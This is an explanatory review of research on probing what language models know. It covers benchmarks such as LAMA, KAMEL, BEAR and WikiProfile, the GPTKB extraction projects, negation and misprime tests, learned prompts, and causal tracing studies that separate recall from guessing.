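Adding four solved examples to the prompt more than doubled the average score of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, without changing its parameters. A low score on one wording is therefore poor evidence that a fact is missing from the model. But the last column probably overstates what the models know, because it counts a fact if even one of a hundred or more wordings produces the right answer, and a model that guesses differently each time will sometimes be right by chance.

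LAMA's score is a lower bound on how many correct answers one can get from a model, but it may not be a lower bound on how many facts the model has stored, because some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT may have succeeded on Google-RE by learning which names often occur together, without learning what the sentences state. They also found that BERT did better when the object appeared often in its training text, but not when the subject did. Later critics attribute much of LAMA's scores to educated guessing.

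### Longer answers and next-token models

LAMA's single-token limit also affects which facts it tests. Words common enough to be one token in every model's vocabulary tend to name well-known things, so the answers to geographical questions are mostly countries and large cities. Kalo and Fichtel built KAMEL to cover a wider range. It has 234 relations with 200 test questions each. Answers can be any length and can include numbers and alternative names such as "USA", and a question can have up to ten correct answers. All the facts appear in Wikipedia, which is part of most models' training text.

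KAMEL is for next-token models, which write out their answers. The prompt contains up to ten solved questions of the same type, to show the format, followed by the test question, such as which languages Natalie Portman speaks. Suppose the model lists four languages, three of them correct, and the full answer has five. Its precision is 75 per cent and its recall is 60 per cent. The score, F1, combines the two and is about 67 per cent in this case.

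The best model was OPT-13b, a next-token model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. It scored 52.90 per cent on LAMA and 17.62 per cent on KAMEL, where always giving the most common answer scores 9.7 per cent. The extra relations in KAMEL explain only part of the drop, because OPT-13b still scored only 23.99 per cent on the 40 relations that the tests share. KAMEL samples its facts at random, and many concern obscure subjects. Most questions about shared borders, for example, are about small municipalities, and OPT-13b got none of them right. It also got no birth years right, and was wrong by 59 years on average. Its best result was 93 per cent on animal breeds, but most of the animals are racehorses and the answer is nearly always "Thoroughbred".

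BEAR, the test by Wiland and colleagues that ranks whole sentences by their log-likelihood, uses better-known facts. Its 7,731 items cover 60 relations, and the smaller version that most people use leaves out anything whose Wikipedia page had fewer than 10,000 views over about seven years. The researchers also removed subjects that give the answer away, such as "Apple Watch" for a question about its maker. Within each relation, every answer is correct equally often, so a model gains no advantage by always naming the most common one. Random guessing scores 4.7 per cent.

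OPT-13b scored 45.4 per cent on BEAR, compared with about half on LAMA and a sixth on KAMEL. The tests are scored differently (BEAR offers a list of candidates), but much of the variation comes from the choice of facts. Each percentage therefore applies only to the facts in that test, and there is no obvious way to draw a fair sample of all facts.

Such scores are more useful for comparing models. Among the 22 that Wiland and colleagues tested, the larger BERT scored 19.9 per cent and Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 66.9. Within the OPT family, scores rose steadily with size, from 16.4 per cent at 125 million parameters to 47.9 at 30 billion. Newer models also did better than older ones of the same size. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 62.4 per cent, while its OPT counterpart scored 43.8. At around 350 million parameters, masked models did slightly better than next-token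 models.

### Having a model list what it knows

A fixed test can only find facts that its designers thought to include. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call this availability bias, and they tried to avoid it by having a model supply the facts. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the name of the engineer Vannevar Bush and asked for triples about him. The answers included MIT and his birthplace, Everett, Massachusetts. A program then asked for triples about each of these, and so on, and after ten steps it had collected 101 million triples about 2.9 million people, places and other things. The result, GPTKB, took 27 hours and cost $3,500.

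The total is a poor measure of how much GPT-4o-mini knows. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) notes that the ten-step limit was artificial, so the model could have continued. The model also made up some of the material, including fictional characters such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". When another model compared a sample of triples with web search results, it judged 31 per cent true, 61 per cent plausible and 7 per cent false. The prompt may also have affected the length of the lists more than the model's knowledge did, because most subjects had close to either 10 or 50 triples.

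Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, repeated the exercise with the larger GPT-4.1, for $14,000. According to *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025), the resulting collection has quite a different focus from existing knowledge bases, and different biases. It still identified things by name alone, which merges the city of Munich with the film *Munich* and treats New York City and "The Big Apple" as separate places.

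*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a method that gives each thing an identifier and a short description. Whenever a name comes up, a model compares it with similar entries and decides whether it refers to something new. The run used GPT-5.1, took 70 days and cost $6,992. It produced 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million things. In a sample of 1,000 of those things, 36.8 per cent were missing from Wikidata, so a fixed test drawn from Wikidata could not have covered them.

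Anyone can browse the collection on a public website or query it in plain English. In *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), human checkers found 94.5 per cent of 200 sampled triples true and 2 per cent false. Some of the improvement on the original 31 per cent came from a change in the checking method rather than from a better model. When an automatic judge was given the triples without their descriptions, the share it rated true fell from 92.8 to 80 per cent, probably because it was not always clear what a name referred to.

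*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) lets users build such a collection for a model, language and topic of their choice. The paper describes one on San Francisco from OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, which wrongly places the Transamerica Pyramid's two wings near its base instead of near the top. Google's Gemma 4 26B produced 63,900 facts about the city in Spanish and 51,200 in English. It seems unlikely that the model knows more about San Francisco in Spanish, so the size of a list seems a poor measure of knowledge. Giordano and colleagues regard these collections as a lower bound too, because a different prompt might bring out more facts.

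### Removing facts from the training text

None of these tests shows where a model learned a fact. One way to find out is to remove the fact from the training text and see whether the model still gets it right. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* to test whether a model can use a fact in Persian that it learned only in English.

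They started with a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text, with some English mixed in so that it would not forget what it had learned. They trained several versions, each on a differently edited Persian text, and tested them on 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. A version got a fact right if it gave the true sentence a higher score than four false ones. In the harder condition, the wrong answers resembled the right one. For an Iranian person's birthplace, for example, they were other large Iranian cities. In the easier condition, they were random answers from the same relation. The table shows the percentage of facts each version got right in Persian. Random choice would score 20.

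| Persian training text | Similar wrong answers | Random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Complete | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| No sentences with both subject and object | 40.0 | 54.2 |
| No sentences with the subject | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| Neutral sentences in place of those with the subject | 28.0 | 35.2 |
| Similar amount of unrelated text removed | 47.2 | 61.4 |

Removing every sentence that mentioned both Einstein and Princeton, for example, lowered accuracy only modestly. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model could still connect the two when they appeared in different sentences of the same document. Removing every sentence about the subject lowered accuracy much more, by 14 points in the harder condition. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made no real difference, so the drop was not due simply to having less text.

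The model may have failed simply because it had never seen Einstein's name in Persian script. However, the version with neutral sentences, which included the names without the facts, did even worse. This is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the neutral sentences were repetitive, and repetitive text can harm a model.

Some knowledge carried over from English. With all sentences about the subjects removed, the model was right in Persian on 39.9 per cent of the facts it got right in English, and on 24.4 per cent of those it got wrong. Without any Persian training, the figures were 27.5 and 24.1 per cent, so the gap is not just due to some facts being easier. How often the English text mentioned a subject made a large difference. The typical subject with no particular tie to Iran appeared about 196,000 times, and the model carried over 41.5 per cent of the facts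 it knew in English about such subjects. The typical Persian subject appeared 284 times, and the model carried over 25 per cent.

With random wrong answers, the order reversed, and the scores were 55.2 per cent for Persian subjects and 48.7 per cent for the others. When only one of the five cities is in Iran, a Persian name is a strong clue, and the model could pick the right city from the name alone. The models had only 572 million parameters, and English and Persian have different scripts, so more facts might carry over between languages in a larger model or if the languages were more similar.

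## When is a correct answer only a guess?

A model can guess an answer from a name, as in the Persian test, even without a list of possible answers. Soon after LAMA appeared, researchers began looking for correct answers that a model could reach without having learned the fact, and they found many. The clue to such an answer may be in the subject's name, the wording of the template, the text before the blank, or the example facts that a program used to tune the prompt.

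### Names that give the answer away

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) compare BERT to a person taking a quiz. Asked for the native language of the actor Jean Marais, the person correctly says French. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, they say Italian. The score is 50 per cent, but the mistake suggests that both answers were guesses from the name. The smaller version of BERT gave the same two answers. It was also wrong about three other French-speaking actors, predicting Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

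To find out how much such guesses contribute to BERT's score, Poerner and colleagues removed facts with helpful names from the Wikidata and Google-RE parts of LAMA. One filter deletes a fact if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by _". It removed 12 per cent of all facts and 81 per cent of those about manufacturers. A separate filter for people puts each part of the person's name into a new prompt, such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: _", and deletes the fact if the right answer is among BERT's top three predictions. This removed 58 per cent of the facts about native languages. The researchers called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

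The table shows P@1 in per cent. For the last column, the researchers replaced the subject's name with a list of numbers representing that person or thing. Another program had learned these numbers from Wikipedia's text and links.

| Facts | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-base, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| Without answers contained in names | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
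| LAMA-UHN | 20.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

The smaller BERT lost nearly a third of its score. This probably wasn't mainly because the filters left harder facts, since the version that never saw the names lost less than one point. But we can't conclude from the filters that every deleted answer was a guess. BERT may have stored Jean Marais's native language and also associated "Jean" with French, in which case a correct answer is only weak evidence that it stored the fact.

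Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, measured which words of a sentence BERT uses to fill in a blank. For example, they masked the date in a Wikipedia sentence about the death of Columbus, then masked other words too, to see how far the right date fell in BERT's ranking. They scored each prediction as one divided by the rank of the right answer. Masking the words that determine the answer (here "Columbus" and "died") lowered the larger BERT model's score by an average of 0.16 across such sentences. Masking the same number of words next to the blank lowered it by 0.41, and masking random words lowered it by 0.10.

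Neighbouring words also indicate what kind of word fits the blank, so their large effect on BERT's predictions doesn't by itself show that BERT was guessing. The more telling result is that BERT did better on template questions about a fact when its predictions had depended more on the words that determine the answer.

### Answers that come from the template

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that the template largely determines BERT's answers, whatever the subject. LAMA makes this hard to notice because its answers are unevenly distributed. In an average relation, the five most common answers account for 48 per cent of the facts, so a template that favours those answers will score well.

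Cao and colleagues therefore built a balanced test, WIKI-UNI, from the same 41 relations. Within each relation, every answer is correct equally often, and the top five answers account for only about 8 per cent of the facts. BERT's predictions should have spread out too if it were retrieving facts, but its five most common predictions still filled 52 per cent of the blanks on WIKI-UNI, compared with 58 per cent on LAMA. The larger BERT's P@1 fell from 30.36 per cent on LAMA to 16.47 per cent on WIKI-UNI.

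Cao and colleagues also masked the subject, leaving "_ was born in _", so that BERT had only the template to go on when filling the second blank. In more than half of the relations, these predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution of BERT's predictions for real subjects. They call this "guided guessing", in which the template supplies a set of likely answers and the subject has a moderate influence on the choice.

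This seems right for many relations, but too strong for BERT as a whole. Always giving the most common answer would score about 1.7 per cent on WIKI-UNI, and BERT scored nearly ten times that, so the subject must have made a substantial difference. Some of the fall from LAMA may also be due to harder facts, because a balanced test has more rare answers, and Petroni and colleagues had already found that BERT does worse on answers that were rare in its training text.

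Solved examples can raise a model's score without helping it find the right fact. When Cao and colleagues put ten of them before each blank, BERT's P@1 rose from 30.36 to 36.23 per cent. The examples mainly showed BERT what type of answer to give. For questions about employers, the share of predictions that were businesses rose by 99 percentage points. Among candidates of the right type, the correct answer moved up in rank in 33 per cent of cases, moved down in 31 per cent and kept its rank in the rest, which is about what chance would produce. Part of Llama 3's large gain from four examples, described in the previous section, may have the same explanation, although Cao and colleagues tested only masked models.

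Adding background text creates a similar problem. The researchers retrieved a paragraph for each question and placed it before the blank, which raised BERT's P@1 from 30.36 to 41.44 per cent. The score rose from 34.83 to 64.13 per cent on the 45 per cent of questions whose paragraph contained the answer, and fell slightly, from 25.37 to 23.26 per cent, on the rest.

When the researchers masked the answer inside the paragraph, BERT still scored 35.66 per cent overall. The rest of a paragraph often implies the missing word, as a mention of the Eiffel Tower implies Paris. BERT could reconstruct the masked word in 60 per cent of these paragraphs. Its score rose by 21 points on the questions where it could do so, and by 7 points on the rest.

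The text before the blank does not always determine the answer, though. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) gave BERT sentences that stated a fact, then altered the fact, for example by changing the actor Ryo Kase's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire. With specially tuned prompts, BERT gave the stated answer for 91 per cent of the true sentences but only 56 per cent of the altered ones. A program that only extracts facts from text scored about 58 per cent on both. So some of BERT's correct answers on the true sentences probably came from its parameters, either as stored facts or as guesses based on names like Ryo Kase.

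### "Birds cannot fly"

If a model has learned that birds can fly, it should complete "Birds can _" and "Birds cannot _" differently. Ettinger had found that BERT ignored "not" in a small set of sentences about subjects such as robins. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested this on nearly 43,000 negated sentences made from LAMA. The larger BERT's top prediction was "fly" for both "Birds can _" and "Birds cannot _", with a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence.

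Adding "not" to the sentences in LAMA left the larger BERT's first answer unchanged for 23 per cent of facts in one-to-one relations, 45 per cent in many-to-one relations and 54 per cent in many-to-many relations. In most parts of the test, adding "not" changed BERT's ranking of the possible words less than replacing the subject did.

BERT sometimes responded sensibly to negation, completing "The capital of X is not _" with words such as "known" and "listed", which are more natural there than a city's name. Many negated sentences also have no obvious best completion, and BERT cannot leave a blank empty. But where it predicts "fly" in both the positive and the negated sentence about birds, its correct answer to the positive one is evidence only that it associates birds with flying.

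Kassner and Schütze also placed a misleading word, which they call a misprime, and a question mark before the sentence. BERT completed "Talk? Birds can _" with "talk", and for "Microsoft? Lexus is owned by _" it predicted Microsoft rather than Toyota. They used only facts that the larger BERT had got right without a misprime, so its original score on these was 100 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points its score fell with misprimes.

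| Facts | Random word | Right answer for another subject | Wrong answer BERT had ranked highly | Same, 20 neutral sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| Many-to-one | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| Many-to-many | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Place of birth (Google-RE) | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |

Adding a random word such as "Dinosaurs?" lowered accuracy comparatively little, so the odd format is not the main cause of the drop. Plausible wrong answers caused most of it, even when 20 sentences such as "Good to know." separated them from the question.

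This experiment is weaker evidence of guessing than it appears. A word that has just occurred in a text is quite likely to occur again, so training to predict text should teach a model to raise that word's probability, and this could outweigh a fact the model has stored. The differences between rows are more informative. BERT kept about 70 per cent of its correct answers for one-to-one relations, such as capitals, but almost none for places of birth. BERT's lead over always giving the most common answer was also largest for capitals, so both tests suggest that it had learned those pairs well.

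To find out why BERT handles negation badly, Kassner and Schütze trained a new copy on an artificial language with 200 subjects, 20 adjectives in opposite pairs, and equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. For most subjects the training text contained both "x is good" and "x is not bad", but for some it contained only one, and the model had to infer the other. The model correctly filled 90 per cent of the blanks in sentences it had seen and 20 per cent in those it had to infer. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every test sentence correctly. BERT could therefore learn negation, but training it to fill in blanks had not been enough.

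### Negation in recent models

Newer models still make this mistake. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The questions covered facts, logical reasoning and images. When the models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer, such as "Madrid", to the negated question in 37 to 71 per cent of cases on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 per cent. When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

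These percentages may overstate how often negation causes trouble in ordinary use, because people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and an assistant might reasonably take the "not" for a slip. But other tests also find that the form of a negation matters. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), models' accuracy on logical questions differs dramatically when the same negation is written as a prefix rather than as the word "not". The paper also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun, in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77 per cent of the time under simple negation.

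These failures are poor evidence that a model lacks the fact. In the open models where Yoon and colleagues measured confidence, a model repeated its original answer more often when it was more confident of that answer. They traced the calculation inside four of these models and found that "not" weakens the retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthens a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". If the model's support for "Madrid" is strong enough, it still answers "Madrid" despite this weakening, so a model can fail on the negated question because it has learned the fact so well.

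Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, reach a similar conclusion about six open base models. They used 648 pairs of sentences, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a _" and the same sentence with "not", and compared the probabilities the models gave to two candidate answers. The models chose correctly in 92 to 97 per cent of the positive sentences but only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated ones, where chance would give 50. Yet in at least 95 per cent of pairs, adding "not" shifted the ratio of the two probabilities in the right direction, though often not far enough to make the correct answer the more probable one.

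They trace many of the errors to attention, the part of a network that carries information from one token to another. In the later layers, attention promotes words that commonly go with the negated word, such as "frog" for "amphibian". Cutting off this flow raised accuracy on negated sentences in all six models, for example from 45 to 66 per cent in Mistral-7B. This is the best result of all the starting layers they tried, so it somewhat overstates the gain. Even so, the models had evidently learned something about "not" that their first choice of word did not show.

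### Prompts that learn the answers

If hand-written templates miss facts, a program might find better templates. Shin and colleagues built AutoPrompt, which writes one prompt for each relation. Each prompt starts as the subject, five or seven placeholder tokens and the blank. For one placeholder at a time, AutoPrompt estimates which tokens would most increase the probability of the right answers for a set of example facts. It tests the best candidates, keeps the most successful and repeats the process.

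AutoPrompt's prompts make little sense to a reader. For the position an athlete plays, it put "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive" between the name and the blank. These prompts still raised the smaller BERT's P@1 on LAMA from 31.1 to 43.3 per cent. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) introduced OptiPrompt. BERT converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and OptiPrompt adjusts those numbers directly, so its prompts need not correspond to any words. It scored 48.6 per cent, against 42.2 for AutoPrompt in the same evaluation.

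AutoPrompt used up to 1,000 example facts per relation, none of which were in LAMA, so it seems that a prompt could not learn any of LAMA's answers from them. As Zhong and colleagues put it, learning that Dante was born in Florence should tell you nothing about where John Donne was born. On this view, every extra correct answer must come from BERT, and better prompts raise the lower bound on what the model has stored.

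A model can also use the examples to guess, because they show which answers are common. In the examples, French is the answer for 60 per cent of the facts about native language, and Antarctica for 72 per cent of the facts about which continent a place is in. Always giving the most common answer in the examples scores 17.3 per cent on LAMA. A simple classifier that also connects words in the subject's name with answers scores 24.6 per cent without a language model. It learns, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

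To test whether prompts can pick up these patterns, Zhong and colleagues tuned them on a copy of BERT with random weights. This network had never been trained on any text, so any correct answers had to come from the examples used to tune the prompts. OptiPrompt scored 19.9 per cent with the untrained network and 50.8 per cent with the trained BERT on the same questions. Most of the untrained network's correct answers were the most common answer for the relation.

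AutoPrompt's prompts can lead BERT to guess the most common answer, even though the method scored zero with random weights. A random network may be too hard for it to steer. With the trained BERT, its prompts produced the most common answer more than 95 per cent of the time in six relations. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by barring proper nouns and known answers from the prompts, but they acknowledge that the prompts often just make the most common answer more likely. One prompt contains the word "consecrated" and makes BERT predict "bishop" for every person in the test.

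Even small changes of wording can have this effect. When another method changed "has the position of _" to "has the position of a _", the share of people for whom BERT predicted "bishop" rose from 9.5 to 50.9 per cent. Cao and colleagues found that replacing "X used to work in Y" with "X was born in Y" raised the score on places of work from 11 to 40 per cent. The new template is about birthplace rather than workplace, but it produces answers distributed more like those in LAMA.

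BERT may also have stored some of the facts that can be guessed with a prompt, so subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 does not measure its knowledge. Zhong and colleagues instead divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if the simple classifier got it right, or if a BERT with random weights or random token representations did so after training on the examples. About 31 per cent of the facts were easy. The table shows P@1 in per cent for the smaller BERT.

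| Prompt | All facts | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt gained 27 points over the hand-written prompts on easy facts but only 2 on hard ones. OptiPrompt gained 34 on easy facts and 9 on hard ones. Most of the improvement was therefore on facts whose answers the examples could have supplied. OptiPrompt's 9 points on hard facts are still reasonable evidence that it also retrieved more of what BERT had stored, although some hard facts may follow patterns that the three controls missed. On one-to-one relations, where knowing the common answers does not help, OptiPrompt scored 59.6 per cent and the hand-written prompts scored 68.0 per cent.

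### Looking for recall inside the model

All of these studies infer guessing from a model's answers. Saynova and colleagues asked whether the model's internal calculations also differ when it recalls a fact and when it guesses. They first collected prompts for four cases, separately for GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2, because models differ in what they have stored and in how they guess. The examples below are for GPT-2 XL.

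| Case | How the researchers chose the prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences that do not continue with a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Little-known subjects; the answer appears for only one wording | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" |
| Heuristic | Invented subjects; the answer appears for at least five wordings and matches one known cue | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
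| Recall | Better-known subjects; the answer is correct, appears for at least five wordings and matches no known cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

An answer "appears" for a wording if it is among the model's top three predictions. The cues are those that Poerner and Cao identified. The program checks whether the answer is part of the subject's name, whether the model associates the name with the place given as the answer, and whether the answer is still among the top ten predictions when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject. Wikipedia page views served as a rough measure of how likely the model was to have stored facts about a subject.

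The researchers then used causal tracing, a method from earlier work by Meng and colleagues. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and in each layer it has a list of numbers for every token. The program runs the prompt normally, saves these numbers and notes the probability of the answer. It runs the prompt again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which usually makes the answer much less likely. Finally, it repeats the noisy run but restores the saved numbers at one token in one layer. The effect of that place is the share of the lost probability that returns:

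effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / |p_normal − p_noisy|

Suppose the model gives "Singapore" a probability of 0.60 normally, 0.10 with noise, and 0.35 after the program restores one place (these numbers are invented). Restoring that place recovers 0.25 of the 0.50 lost, an effect of one half, so the restored place carries much of the information the model needs for its answer.

For recalled facts, the effect peaked in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, in the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. Meng and colleagues had found the same peak and took it as a sign that the model retrieves facts there. For ordinary text and guesses, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most, while for heuristic answers no location was clearly decisive.

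In a related test, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject to the end of the prompt. This reduced the answer's probability by about 80 per cent for recalled facts, 40 per cent for guesses and 7 per cent for ordinary text.

An equal mixture of recalled facts, heuristics and guesses also produced the peak in the middle layers, although two-thirds of the mixture was not recall. Earlier studies of how models retrieve facts may therefore have drawn conclusions about recall from samples that contained many guesses. Saynova and colleagues checked a set of 1,209 correct GPT-2 XL answers that such studies often use. They found possible cues in 510 and estimated that only about 478 were likely to be recall. Eight prompts contained "not", so the answer counted as correct made the sentence false.

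They also trained a small network to identify the case from the causal tracing results. It was right 72 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. For GPT-2 XL, however, it mislabelled about a fifth of the recalled facts as heuristics.

The results show that the four sets of prompts differ inside the model, but the sets differ in more than whether the model recalls the answer. The heuristic prompts are about invented people and the recall prompts are about real, fairly well-known ones, so the network could be detecting whether a name is familiar. For a sentence such as "Astrid Lindgren was born in", detecting familiarity would not show whether the model recalled the answer or guessed it, because the name is familiar and also sounds Swedish. The recall set deliberately leaves out such cases, which are the ones in dispute.

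The labels are also uncertain. Thomas Ong counts as an example of recall, but Ong is a common surname in Singapore, and the name filter missed it. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects for which the filters found no cue. One was "philosophy" for "Nina Schopenhauer", probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that the filters miss some cues and that results change for answers with low probabilities. Blocking information from the subject had surprisingly little effect on answers that supposedly came from a person's name, a result they leave for further study.

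A better test would use facts whose presence in or absence from the training text is known. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with and one without the sentences that state where someone was born, much as Oji and colleagues did for Persian. The person's name would still appear in both sets of training text, so it would give both copies the same clue to the birthplace. If causal tracing still showed a difference between their answers, that would be much stronger evidence of recall.

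## Can a model hold a fact that it fails to give?

A wrong answer can be as misleading as a lucky guess, because the model may never have learned the fact or may have stored it in a way that the question does not bring out. Petroni and colleagues allowed for this when they called LAMA's scores a lower bound on what a model knows. Later researchers tried to measure how much such tests miss.

### The same fact in other words

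BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft, the right answer, second when completing "DirectX is developed by _". Jiang, Xu and colleagues found in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) that changing the template to "_ released the DirectX" moved Microsoft to first place. They collected many alternative templates for each of LAMA's relations. One program searched Wikipedia for sentences that mentioned both parts of a known fact and kept the words connecting them. Another translated templates into German and back to produce paraphrases.

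The table shows the percentage of T-REx facts that BERT got right. The combination is a weighted average of the log-probabilities from all the templates for a relation, with weights fitted to a separate set of facts.

| Wording | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's own template | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single template per relation | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Weighted combination | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Right with at least one template | 52.6 | 56.1 |

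Some of the gain came from replacing awkward templates. Accuracy on people's religions rose by 60 percentage points when "X who converted to Y" replaced "X is affiliated with the Y religion". The old template needs an adjective such as "Islamic", but the expected answers are nouns such as "Islam". Changing "plays in Y position" to "plays at Y position" added 23 points.

The fitted weights could also favour common answers, as trained prompts do. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated a second score in which every distinct answer counts equally, however many facts share it. On this score the combination raised the larger BERT from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent, a gain of 5 points instead of nearly 12. Better wording brought out more facts, but a good part of the improvement was on common answers.

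Solved examples can make up for a vague template. Rodmarton is an English village, but BERT completes "Rodmarton is a _" with "farmer" or "businessman". When Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, put a sentence stating that an airport is an airport before this prompt, BERT's top two predictions became "town" and "village". Ten examples about similar subjects raised the larger BERT's score on T-REx from 32.5 to 44.8 per cent. On Google-RE, LAMA's facts about births and deaths, the same method lowered the score from 10.5 to 7 per cent. The researchers suspect that BERT had been guessing many places of birth and death from people's names, and that the examples interfered with this guessing.

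A model that firmly holds a fact should give the same answer whatever the wording. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, using ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 relations. One pair is "*Homeland* premiered on _" and "*Homeland* originally aired on _". For each fact, the researchers compared the model's two answers for every pair of templates. BERT chose from a list of the relation's possible answers, which made the test easier than LAMA.

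The larger BERT gave matching answers in 61.1 per cent of pairs. It got 65.7 per cent of the facts right with at least one template, but only 29.5 per cent with all of them. (Consistency alone does not show knowledge, since a program that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent.)

No template got BERT to produce a third of the facts, and Elazar and colleagues take this as evidence that it had not stored them. BERT got another 36 per cent right with some wordings and wrong with others. These could be stored facts or lucky guesses, and telling them apart requires a separate test of whether the model has stored the fact.

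### Empty shelves and lost keys

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built such a test, the WikiProfile benchmark, in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. In the title, "empty shelves" stands for facts a model has not stored, and "lost keys" for facts it has stored but cannot retrieve.

To find out whether a model has stored a fact, researchers give it the kind of text from which it probably learned the fact. In one example, the model receives the opening of the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a Scottish band, up to the word "bassist", and should continue with "Bobby Paterson". A second task gives the same text but ends by asking for the bassist's name, because a chatbot may continue an article in some other reasonable way. The context is about 100 words long and does not contain the answer.

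The model attempts each task eight times, and another model grades the answers. The score for a task is

score = correct / (correct + incorrect)

which leaves out answers too vague to grade. A model *encodes* a fact if it scores above one half on at least one of the two tasks.

To *know* the fact, the model must score above one half on each of four questions asked without the article. Two ask which bassist formed Love and Money with three members of the band Friends Again. The other two ask the reverse, which band Bobby Paterson formed with those three musicians. Each pair has one question close to the article's wording and one in everyday language. Encoding requires only one success because, on this view, a model can continue the article correctly only if the fact is in its parameters. The model must pass all four questions to know the fact because knowing it should not depend on how someone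 asks.

Calderon and colleagues test knowing both with and without thinking, which is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. They test encoding only without thinking, so that the model has less chance to work the answer out. The combinations give five profiles, shown here for the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester.

| Profile | What the model does |
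|---|---|
| Encoding failure | It cannot complete the article's sentence about the gig, and fails at least one of the four questions even with thinking. |
| Recall failure | It completes the sentence, but even with thinking it fails a question, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk. |
| Direct recall | It completes the sentence and answers all four questions without thinking. |
| Recall with thinking | It completes the sentence, but needs thinking to answer all four questions. |
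| Inference without encoding | It cannot complete the sentence, but answers all four questions with thinking, perhaps because it recalls that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands played at the Boardwalk. |

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts. The researchers tested 13 models and collected more than 4 million answers. The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for six of the models. Gemma is Google's family of small open models.

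| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

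GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall about 25 to 33 per cent of the facts despite having encoded them. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but encoded fewer facts, at 92.1 per cent.

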